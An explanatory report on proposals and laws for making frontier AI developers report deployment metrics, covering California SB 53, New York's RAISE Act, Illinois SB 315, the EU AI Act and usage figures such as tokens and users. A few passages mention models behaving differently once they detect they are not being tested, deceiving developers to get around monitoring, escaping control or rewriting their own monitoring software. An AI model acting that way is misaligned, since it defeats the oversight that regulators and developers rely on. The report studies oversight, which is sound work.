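# Mandatory reporting of deployment metrics by frontier AI developers

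## What are deployment metrics, and why would an oversight body want them?

A deployment metric is a number that describes how an artificial intelligence (AI) model was used over a stated period, such as how many people used it in March, how many tasks it completed, how its customers are spread across industries, how often a person checked its work, or how often it went wrong. A metric needs a clear definition and a period, as in "requests from hospital accounts, January to March"; "hospitals rely on it heavily" is only an impression. The companies that build AI models already count many such things for their own purposes, such as billing and catching abuse, but governments see few of the results. Mandatory reporting would require the companies to send some of these numbers to an oversight body, a public authority that can act on them, such as a state agency or the EU's AI Office.

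The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. California's 2025 law SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The model behind ChatGPT is a familiar example, and OpenAI, which trained it, is its developer. A deployer is whoever puts a model to work, such as a recruitment firm that uses one to sort job applications. A frontier developer is usually both, because it runs its own app. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, notes that the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight, monitor the system in use and keep the logs under their control. The recruitment firm may therefore hold some deployment data that the model's developer never sees.

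Deployment is external when customers use the model, as when a student has a chatbot explain a chemistry problem. It is internal when the developer uses its own model, as when an engineer has an unreleased model write code for its successor. SB 53 uses "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a model available to a third party, and covers internal use in separate provisions. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers typically run internal models as agents, systems that carry out a long series of steps on their own, in research and development. Outsiders cannot observe this work directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for a few measures of it, including how extensively developers use AI in high-stakes decisions.

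### How a metric differs from a test result, an incident report or a risk assessment

Developers produce test results before release by giving the model problems to solve or having specialists try to make it misbehave. An incident report describes one harmful or dangerous event after it happens. According to AGORA's text of California's law, a report there must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A risk assessment is an argument in prose about what could go wrong, how likely the company thinks it is and what it has done in response.

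None of these documents has to show how much the model is used. Metrics reported on a fixed schedule arrive whether or not anything has gone wrong, in a form that an analyst can compare with last quarter's. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists "usage trends and statistics" as a separate reportable item from risk assessments and safety incidents. The paper proposes sending usage data only to governments, because details of deployment are commercially sensitive, while information on risks and harms would also go to other developers and outside experts.

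The different kinds of information support one another. If a risk assessment describes some form of misuse as rare, the authority can compare that claim with a count of how often the company's filters caught it.

### Why tests before release cannot replace data from use

The official version of the argument comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, which held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on the subject. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report that pre-release testing mostly takes place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They add that a model may give different responses to the same input, so one good answer is weak evidence about the next.

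Testing can miss rare mistakes that occur many times in deployment. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake on any given task, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the mistake. Ten million tasks of real use would produce it around a hundred times.

Real use also differs in kind from testing. Customers connect models to web browsers, databases and other software, and the combination may be able to do things that the model alone could not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that testers may give a model less computing power or poorer tools than later users will, and that a capability test measures what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. The risk depends on who uses the model and for what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.,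 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. A model that behaves well in a test may then behave differently once deployed, which makes test results less reliable than they were.

Deployment metrics are most useful for failures that happen often enough to count, and for facts that no test could reveal because they do not exist until people start using the model, such as the number of hospitals that have come to depend on it. They would be a poor substitute for testing before release when a catastrophe might happen only once, because metrics mostly record harm after it occurs and the first informative data point could be the catastrophe itself.

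### Three categories of information from use

This material is usually sorted by three questions, which *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) phrases as follows: who uses AI, how do they use it, and which harms result? The division comes from *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), and Ziosi and colleagues still use it in 2026.

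*Model integration and usage information* is about who uses a model. It covers the total volume of use, the split by industry and region, and the minutes of downtime per month. The host, the company whose servers run the model, usually holds this information. The host may be the developer, as with OpenAI, or another company, such as Microsoft, which has hosted a model from the French developer Mistral. The figures are coarse and contain little about individuals, but a competitor could use a breakdown by industry to find gaps in the market.

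*Application usage information* covers what people use the model for, such as screening CVs or seeking therapy or medical advice, and whether the application can act through tools such as a browser. The company that built the application usually holds this information. It is more revealing but also more private, especially when it includes the text of conversations, which Stein and colleagues would collect only in anonymised form and with the user's consent.

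*Impact and incident information* covers harms, near misses, wider social effects and misuse statistics, such as the number of refused requests and closed accounts. Companies hold part of this information, but much of the rest is in complaints, news reports and police files. A company's own monitoring is incomplete even for plain technical failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

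Stein and colleagues care most about connecting the categories. In hiring, for example, complaints from rejected applicants may look like unrelated grievances against many employers. If integration data show that most of those employers rely on the same two models, and application data show that the models reject candidates before any person reads the file, the authority has a common cause to investigate.

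### The information gap

Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that in most cases governments do not know whether their own courts or utility companies use AI. Kolt and colleagues call this an information deficit between industry and government. As a symptom, they cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models at all, even though this broad class includes frontier models. The situation has improved only a little since then. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have published high-level, anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure overall is limited and researchers often have to piece together how AI is used from surveys, public registries and whatever companies volunteer.

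Developers themselves lack complete data on how their models are used. Customers expect confidentiality from the company that hosts their application, so the host may process their data only in anonymised form. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer may learn nothing about how it is used. A reporting duty on developers alone would therefore close only part of the information gap. Governments have narrowed similar gaps in other fields with little controversy. For example, Stein and colleagues note that the UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from the firms that process card transactions.

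### Counting incidents against use

The amount of use is the denominator that turns a count of incidents into a rate. For example, an AI agent might have the following record over two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 60 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent has become four times safer per task, but someone who sees only the first row will conclude that it has become more dangerous. The rate is the better guide to whether the safeguards are improving, but the count also matters because the people who deal with the damage have ten more incidents to handle.

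Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three quantities that a raw count runs together. As a formula:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms that someone reports

The count changes when any factor changes. If the share of harms that people report had fallen by three quarters between the two periods above, the agent would be just as dangerous per task as before.

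As an example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often US users seek help from a chatbot with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot either encourages the idea or fails to discourage it. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and scaled it up to all chatbots. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's published scores for good and bad replies, they estimated that 2.4 million of these conversations were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 while the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60 per cent to about a third.

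These estimates are shaky because they assume that every chatbot's users and replies resemble ChatGPT's. OpenAI's scores also came from "challenging" conversations, which may make ordinary ones look worse than they are. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated their own uncertainty, they found a 58.6 per cent probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a probability of nearly a third that there was no clear trend. This uncertainty is an argument for reporting, because two figures from each large company, the number of such conversations and the share with a bad reply, would have replaced most of the guesswork. As of May 2026, Google had not released the number of such conversations for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

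A denominator can mislead too. Suppose all 50 million additional tasks in the table were email summaries, which cause no incidents, while coding tasks stayed at 10 million and caused all 30 incidents. The overall rate would still fall to 0.5 per million, but the rate for coding would rise from 2 to 3. An authority that received only the total would relax just as coding incidents became more frequent, which is why proposals tend to ask for usage by type of task.

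The numerator must be defined as carefully as the denominator. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and how to count harm spread over many deployments of one model. Legal definitions also differ. The EU's "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened, while California's "critical safety incident" also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one has been harmed yet. The same event could therefore raise the incident rate under California's definition but not under the EU's.

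### What an authority could decide with the numbers

The most immediate use of deployment metrics is choosing where to inspect. An agency with a small staff cannot visit every hospital, bank and power company that has bought access to a model, but a breakdown of use by industry would let it start with the industries where reliance is heaviest or growing fastest.

Trends in use and in harm per use can help an oversight body decide when to demand safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a response to each combination. If both are rising, they call for urgent investigation and possibly regulation. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, existing controls seem to be working, and the authority should check that they continue to work. If use is falling but harm per use is rising, this suggests that a smaller group is in worse trouble and needs targeted protection. If both are falling,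 the authority may not need to do anything more. Stein and Dunlop would also consider the type of use by itself, so a regulator could require more reliability from a model used in hiring or critical infrastructure than from one used for homework help.

Deployment metrics would also help officials respond to emergencies. If a developer had to withdraw a model overnight because of a dangerous flaw, officials would need to know how many emergency call centres or payment systems would stop working, and where. An incident report about the flaw would not contain that information, and there would be little time to collect it that night.

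Finally, a series of figures from before and after a new rule could show whether the rule works. Mengesha and colleagues see a change from a rising rate to a falling one as a possible sign of success, though they concede that public data are currently too coarse to line up with the dates of a policy. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Regular figures would shorten the wait for proof without removing the dilemma.

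### The objection that no one can act on the number

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a number no one can act on only burdens the company that compiles it and the office that files it. Evidence from other industries gives this objection some support. Stein and colleagues observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best together with standard corrective actions, and that investigating transport accidents has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests, but does not prove, that much of the benefit comes from the institutions that use the data. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) likewise ties accountability to the capacity to detect harms, preserve evidence and alter or withdraw a system that fails. Kolt and colleagues would want any government body that receives the data to have secure storage, technical competence,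 independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond.

The best reply is that some figures have to be collected before anyone knows how they will be used. An official who wants to find out in 2028 whether a 2027 rule worked will need the numbers for 2026, and nobody can collect them afterwards if the companies never recorded them using a common definition. But this reply would justify almost any request, so it isn't enough to justify a long list of metrics. Stein and colleagues suggest that a government ask for a few data points, analyse them, and decide what to request next based on how useful they were. A sensible condition would be that whoever proposes a metric can name the office that will read it and a decision that a different value would change. Not everything in Stein and colleagues' own catalogue would meet this condition. Minutes of downtime look doubtful because, as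 they admit, competition already gives companies a reason to keep downtime low.

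## What must frontier AI developers report today?

As of early December 2026, the largest US developers must send California a summary of certain risk assessments about four times a year and report serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and the EU has its own reporting rules. None of these laws requires developers to report how many tasks their models complete or how often a person checks the results, although the European Commission can ask for these figures. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

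### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the paperwork falls on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and controls catastrophic risk, and review it every year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. In addition to these public documents, the state receives regular summaries about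 internal use and incident reports.

The summary is the only regular report that the law requires developers to send the state. Every three months, a developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. The law does not require a new assessment each quarter or specify what a summary must contain, and a developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it notifies the state in writing. A developer could therefore include figures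 on internal use if it thought them relevant, or file two paragraphs with no figures.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $20 million worth of a customer's records without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report this only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Loss of control alone counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. Even a complete set of these reports would therefore omit most of what customers would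 call failures.

Both kinds of filing go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may include a yearly count, but the office will have no denominator for calculating an incident rate.

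The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the Attorney General must seek it in court. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text follows California's closely, often word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs mainly in requiring faster reporting and being somewhat stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that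 one has. It needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. Penalties for large developers rise to $3 million after a first violation.

New York also requires each large developer to register by filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, including anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of a privately held developer. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. The statute assigns registration to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The Paypers identifies it as the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register through its portal by 1 January. The disclosure statement does not cover deployment metrics, such as how many New York hospitals use a developer's model.

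The office may be able to find out, however, because section 1429 of the act lets it make rules to implement the law and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. This is probably the most direct route to deployment metrics in any of the three states, because it would not need a new statute. A developer could object that the power to "consider" a requirement does not include the power to impose one, but the preceding sentence of the section gives the office a general power to make rules, which weakens that objection.

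Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to the National Law Review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the three-monthly summaries, the 72-hour deadline and the registration requirement, with yearly renewal. The state's emergency management agency receives the filings, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. The act sets no later date for the three-monthly summaries or the incident reports, so both appear to start when it takes effect.

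According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the act, which requires no usage figures, so they will have none to verify under it. Illinois also requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make the summaries easier to search and compare, but they can still be written as prose.

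Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since no leading developer is likely to stay out of all three states. If so, that standard does not require developers to report usage figures, because none of the three laws does.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

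Most of the detail is in a code of practice. A developer may follow the code or show by other means that it complies with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems as such. A company that builds a medical triage tool on somebody else's model therefore has no duties under that chapter, even though it may know far more than the model's developer about how doctors use the tool.

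A developer that signs the code gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the model, including how it has been used and how the developer expects people to use it. This covers the model's role in developing, overseeing or testing other models. It is the closest the code comes to requiring deployment metrics, but the description could be as general as "our engineers use the model widely for coding". The AI Office could press for more detail, but the code sets no unit or period of measurement that would let it compare developers' answers.

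Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for a first incident report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The EU requires reports on a wider range of events than the American states do. A death that follows a chatbot's bad advice could count as a serious incident in the EU, but in California it would count only if it also involved, for example, a loss of control.

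Article 91 of the act also lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. This power starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading information.

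The European Commission considers reach when deciding whether to treat a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk. The EU AI Act presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but developers don't have to report that figure regularly. If the Commission requested it from one developer in March and another in October, the two could define users differently, and a single figure from each wouldn't show a trend.

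### Do these duties produce numbers?

| Law | What developers file | With whom | When | Maximum penalty | Figures on use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers: summaries of internal-use risk assessments. All frontier developers: incident reports | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if life is at risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation | None |
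| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if life is at risk | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 or 24 hours; statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | None, but the office may consider further requirements |
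| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | As in New York, plus audit reports from 2028 | Emergency management agency and, for incidents and audits, the Attorney General; a suitable authority if life is at risk | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 or 24 hours; statement and audit yearly | As in New York | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Model Reports and incident reports on models with systemic risk | AI Office | Before market release, with updates; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None on a schedule; the Commission can request them |

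Where the laws require information about use, they mostly require narrative rather than figures. The quantities they involve are revenue, ownership and the computing power used in training, which describe the company or the model. SB 53's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the statute lets each company decide what its summaries look like. An analyst could use the summaries to compare two companies' arguments, but probably not how their models are used.

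Prose has some advantages for describing catastrophic risk, the subject of these statutes. A developer's estimate that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3 per cent would give a false impression of precision, and an honest explanation of how a monitoring system might fail would be more useful. Figures on use provide different information, and a developer could include them in the same filing. A legislature that wanted to keep its law focused on catastrophic risk could still require the few figures that bear on it, such as how much work unreleased models do without supervision.

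### Duties and bills that do require numbers

Article 24 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission can designate a service with more than 45 million as "very large", which brings much heavier duties and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. OpenAI publishes this number for ChatGPT's search feature. It reported about 41.3 million users for the six months to March 2025 and about 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025.

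That series has a definition, a period and a decision that depends on the result. No frontier AI law provides for a metric with all three. Its weakness is that it counts people, so someone who asks one question in a month adds as much to the total as someone who searches all day. It also covers only the search feature and excludes a developer's internal agents.

In the United States, the corresponding proposals lie mostly outside AI safety. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from November 2025, would require large employers to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The duty would fall on companies that use AI, and they would have to judge which changes AI caused, which is difficult. If a firm introduces a chatbot during a bad year for sales and dismisses 200 call-centre workers, its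 managers may not know how many of those jobs the chatbot replaced. One firm could honestly attribute all 200 layoffs to AI, while another with identical facts could honestly attribute none.

A 2026 bill would require environmental reports from data centres above 50 megawatts. Electricity use is easier to measure than the cause of a layoff, and it sets a rough limit on how much computing a site can do. But it doesn't show what the computing is for, since a data centre may train one model, run another for the public and lend some of its machines to a company unconnected with either. An oversight body would learn little from either bill about how a frontier model behaves in use, but both show that legislators are willing to ask companies for numbers when the harm is familiar.

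### Gaps in the coverage of internal deployment

Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other use, and it is the only subject on which all three states require periodic reports. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the 2025 rules in California, New York and the EU cover internal use with how a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cover it. It finds the same three weaknesses in all of them: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators who do not know what systems exist.

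The state laws define "deploy" as giving a model to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report. California and New York partly make up for this by requiring a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours it runs or how far the company relies on its output. Illinois passed its law after their analysis and copied the word without defining it. A usage metric could define the term, for example by counting a model as extensively used once it exceeds a set number of unsupervised tasks per week.

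EU law is less clear on this point. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but its duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on a recital, an explanatory passage in the act's preamble, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. Most internal tools would meet that description. They also conclude that the AI Office would mainly receive a high-level framework for a purely internal system, because the detailed Model Report depends on market release. But if an internal model counts as on the market under the recital, its developer would seem to need to submit a Model Report too. Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the act as untested, so a developer could reasonably take either view until the Commission or a court decides.

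Assessments of internal models go out of date because these models have no release day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January. Through February, engineers retrain it daily on the company's own data and connect it to more tools. By March it may be able to do much that it could not do in January, but no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU code has a similar weakness, since it requires an update when capabilities change materially and the developer judges what is material. Kwon and Casper's criticism applies less to simple counts. A company can tally tasks continuously with little effort, and a threefold rise in tasks between January and March would be visible even if every engineer thought that nothing important had changed.

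The lack of basic knowledge is the most serious of the three. When a product is on sale, customers complain and journalists and researchers try it out. An internal model produces no such signals, so an authority with strong powers to demand information may not know what to ask for. For example, the proposed federal act would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only from companies it already knew to be covered. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular. The companies seem fairly easy to identify, because very few have both the computing power and $500 million in revenue, and New York and Illinois will have them on a register. Their internal systems are harder to identify, because the law requires the register to list the developers but not the models they run internally.

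Kwon and Casper also object that California and New York receive summaries without the underlying evidence and cannot check them. The Illinois audits will narrow that gap from 2028. One remedy they discuss is a trigger based on cumulative inference compute, the total computing power a company has used to run a model rather than train it. They think this threshold would be harder to manipulate than a test of whether the work is important, but admit that it may not correspond to risk. A model that summarises millions of meetings would cross it long before one that spends a week rewriting its own monitoring software.

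### Federal proposals and the argument over preemption

The federal government came close to requiring regular reports in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois has since mirrored this threshold. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industry for defence purposes. Developers would have told the bureau about training runs above the threshold, and owners of very large computing clusters would have reported their clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions on topics including the security of model weights and the results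 of safety tests.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. The proposed reports would have included little about deployment anyway. The proposal concentrated on who was building powerful models and how well they protected them, and none of its listed questions required a developer to disclose how many customers it had.

Several bills in Congress would fill this gap. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a joint effort by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her new version would broaden the rules on reporting incidents. It would also introduce disclosures and audits that deal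 with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop more advanced AI with little human involvement. Such a disclosure rule could require figures on internal use, but it is unclear from the published description whether it would.

Neither the AI Incident Reporting Act nor the Senate bill led by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had become law by early December. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again. The new Congress may be more receptive. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

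Much of the argument is about preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. Supporters of a single federal rule say that companies should not have to satisfy many different legislatures. The state laws so far support that complaint only modestly. A developer already has three agencies to report to and two incident deadlines, 15 days and 72 hours, but the definitions are nearly identical, and each state lets it meet at least the incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. Opponents fear that Congress will override the state laws and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

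As Lau and colleagues describe it, Trahan's new version would make the federal rule a floor, overriding only state laws that are less stringent. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, that deadline would replace California's 15 days, but Illinois could keep its audits. New York's new office could still use its rule-making power to request usage figures that Congress had left out, and other states could see whether the results were worth the trouble. A broader clause would make the federal rule a ceiling by barring states from requiring anything more, so developers would have to report only the deployment metrics that Congress had included in the first version.

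## Which numbers about customers' use should be reported?

Whichever authority first asks for figures on customers' use will have to define each one tightly enough that two companies with identical customers would report identical numbers. That is difficult even for something as familiar as a user. A first draft of a return might look like this:

| Figure | Working definition | Period |
|---|---|---|
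| Active users | Different people who sent the model at least one request | Month |
| Requests and tokens | Requests that the model answered, and the amount of text it processed | Month |
| Use by sector and country | Share of tokens by the end user's industry and country | Quarter |
| Agents' share of work | Share of tokens in runs of several steps without a person's input | Quarter |
| Length of unattended runs | Minutes from one human input to the next: the median and the longest 1 per cent | Quarter |
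| Safeguard flags | Requests that at least one automated filter judged to break the rules | Quarter |
| Accounts banned | Accounts that the company closed for breaking its rules, by reason | Quarter |
| Incident rate | Confirmed incidents per million completed tasks | Quarter |

### The records that companies already keep

Companies could measure volume with the systems they already have. When a customer's software sends a request to a model, the provider returns the answer with a usage record that counts tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service and found that all four produce these records for every request and use them for billing. The records count the customer's input separately from the model's output. They also show "reasoning" tokens, which the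 model generates while working towards an answer, and cached tokens, which the provider stored earlier and does not have to process again.

Ansari concludes that companies could comply quickly if a regulator required this accounting. The conclusion is about whether the technology is in commercial use, and Ansari warns that it depends on the company cooperating. A provider that wanted to falsify its totals would still control the records.

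A usage record might show that account 4471 sent 3,000 tokens at 14:02 and received 800 in reply. The provider can add up millions of such records to get totals by account, model and hour. The record does not show whether the 3,000 tokens were a tax return or a patient's notes, whether anyone read the reply, or whether it did any harm.

To learn the purpose of a request, the provider has to analyse the text, which it may no longer have. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, and some customers have permission to keep their content out of the logs. If a regulator asked in April how hospitals had used a model in January, OpenAI could probably supply token counts but not purposes, unless it had sorted the requests by purpose at the time. A reporting duty would therefore have to specify the categories before the quarter began.

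### Users, requests and tokens

The number of active users is the easiest figure to explain, and it has already had legal consequences for one AI developer. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature, above the 45 million threshold in the Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the European Commission designated the service a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations.

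The EU's measure counts each person once, but a company cannot always tell when two users are the same person. Google reported that its search engine had 355.7 million signed-in and 424.4 million signed-out monthly users in the EU. Someone who searches on a phone while signed in and on an office computer while signed out appears in both figures. Search Engine Land seems to have added the two when it described Google's search engine as nearly 20 times bigger than ChatGPT's. The sum is 780 million, although the EU has only about 450 million inhabitants. Business accounts cause undercounting instead, because a bank's 10,000 employees may all use the model through one account.

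Counts of requests and tokens measure volume better than counts of users, but either can change when use has not. Token counts rise if a new model reasons for longer before answering the same question, and request counts rise if a customer replaces a chatbot with an agent that sends 200 requests to fix one software bug. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so token totals are better for following one company over time than for ranking several. If companies reported both figures, and listed reasoning and cached tokens separately as the usage records already do, an analyst could see which of these changes had happened.

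Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* also recommends that companies share total chat time. This looks less useful, since an hour with the chat left open over lunch may count the same as an hour spent asking for medical advice.

### Industries, countries and purposes

For the breakdown by sector, Stein and colleagues suggest the industry codes that government statisticians use to classify businesses. A provider could attach a code to each account, but many customers are software companies with clients of their own. If a CV-screening firm has one account and 300 employers as clients, the provider's records will show one software company, and the regulator will not see that 300 employers depend on the model. The provider could ask its few hundred largest customers to declare which industries they serve, which would add paperwork but probably cover most of the volume.

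Use is just as hard to break down by country. A French hospital may buy a tool from an Irish company that sends the hospital's requests to a computer in Virginia. The billing address would be in Ireland and the server in the United States, but a health regulator would want to know about use in France. According to Ansari, providers' location data show where a request entered the system and where the provider routed it, and Anthropic let customers choose only between "US" and "global". A return should list use by the end user's country and include a row for "unknown". If that row held 60 per cent of the tokens, the regulator would at least know that the rest of the breakdown covered only 40 per cent.

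Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that companies can report purposes too. Both have used automated classifiers to sort large samples of conversations by topic, so researchers did not have to read them. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT reported that 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, but it covered personal plans, not business accounts. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations by the type of work they resemble and reports mainly shares. From shares alone, a regulator could see that coding was more common than legal work but not how many legal documents the model had drafted.

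Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter most for rare purposes. Suppose 1 per cent of requests are medical, and a classifier recognises all of them but also labels 1 in 100 of the other requests as medical. The company would report a medical share of almost 2 per cent, nearly double the true figure, even though the classifier labelled 99 per cent of requests correctly.

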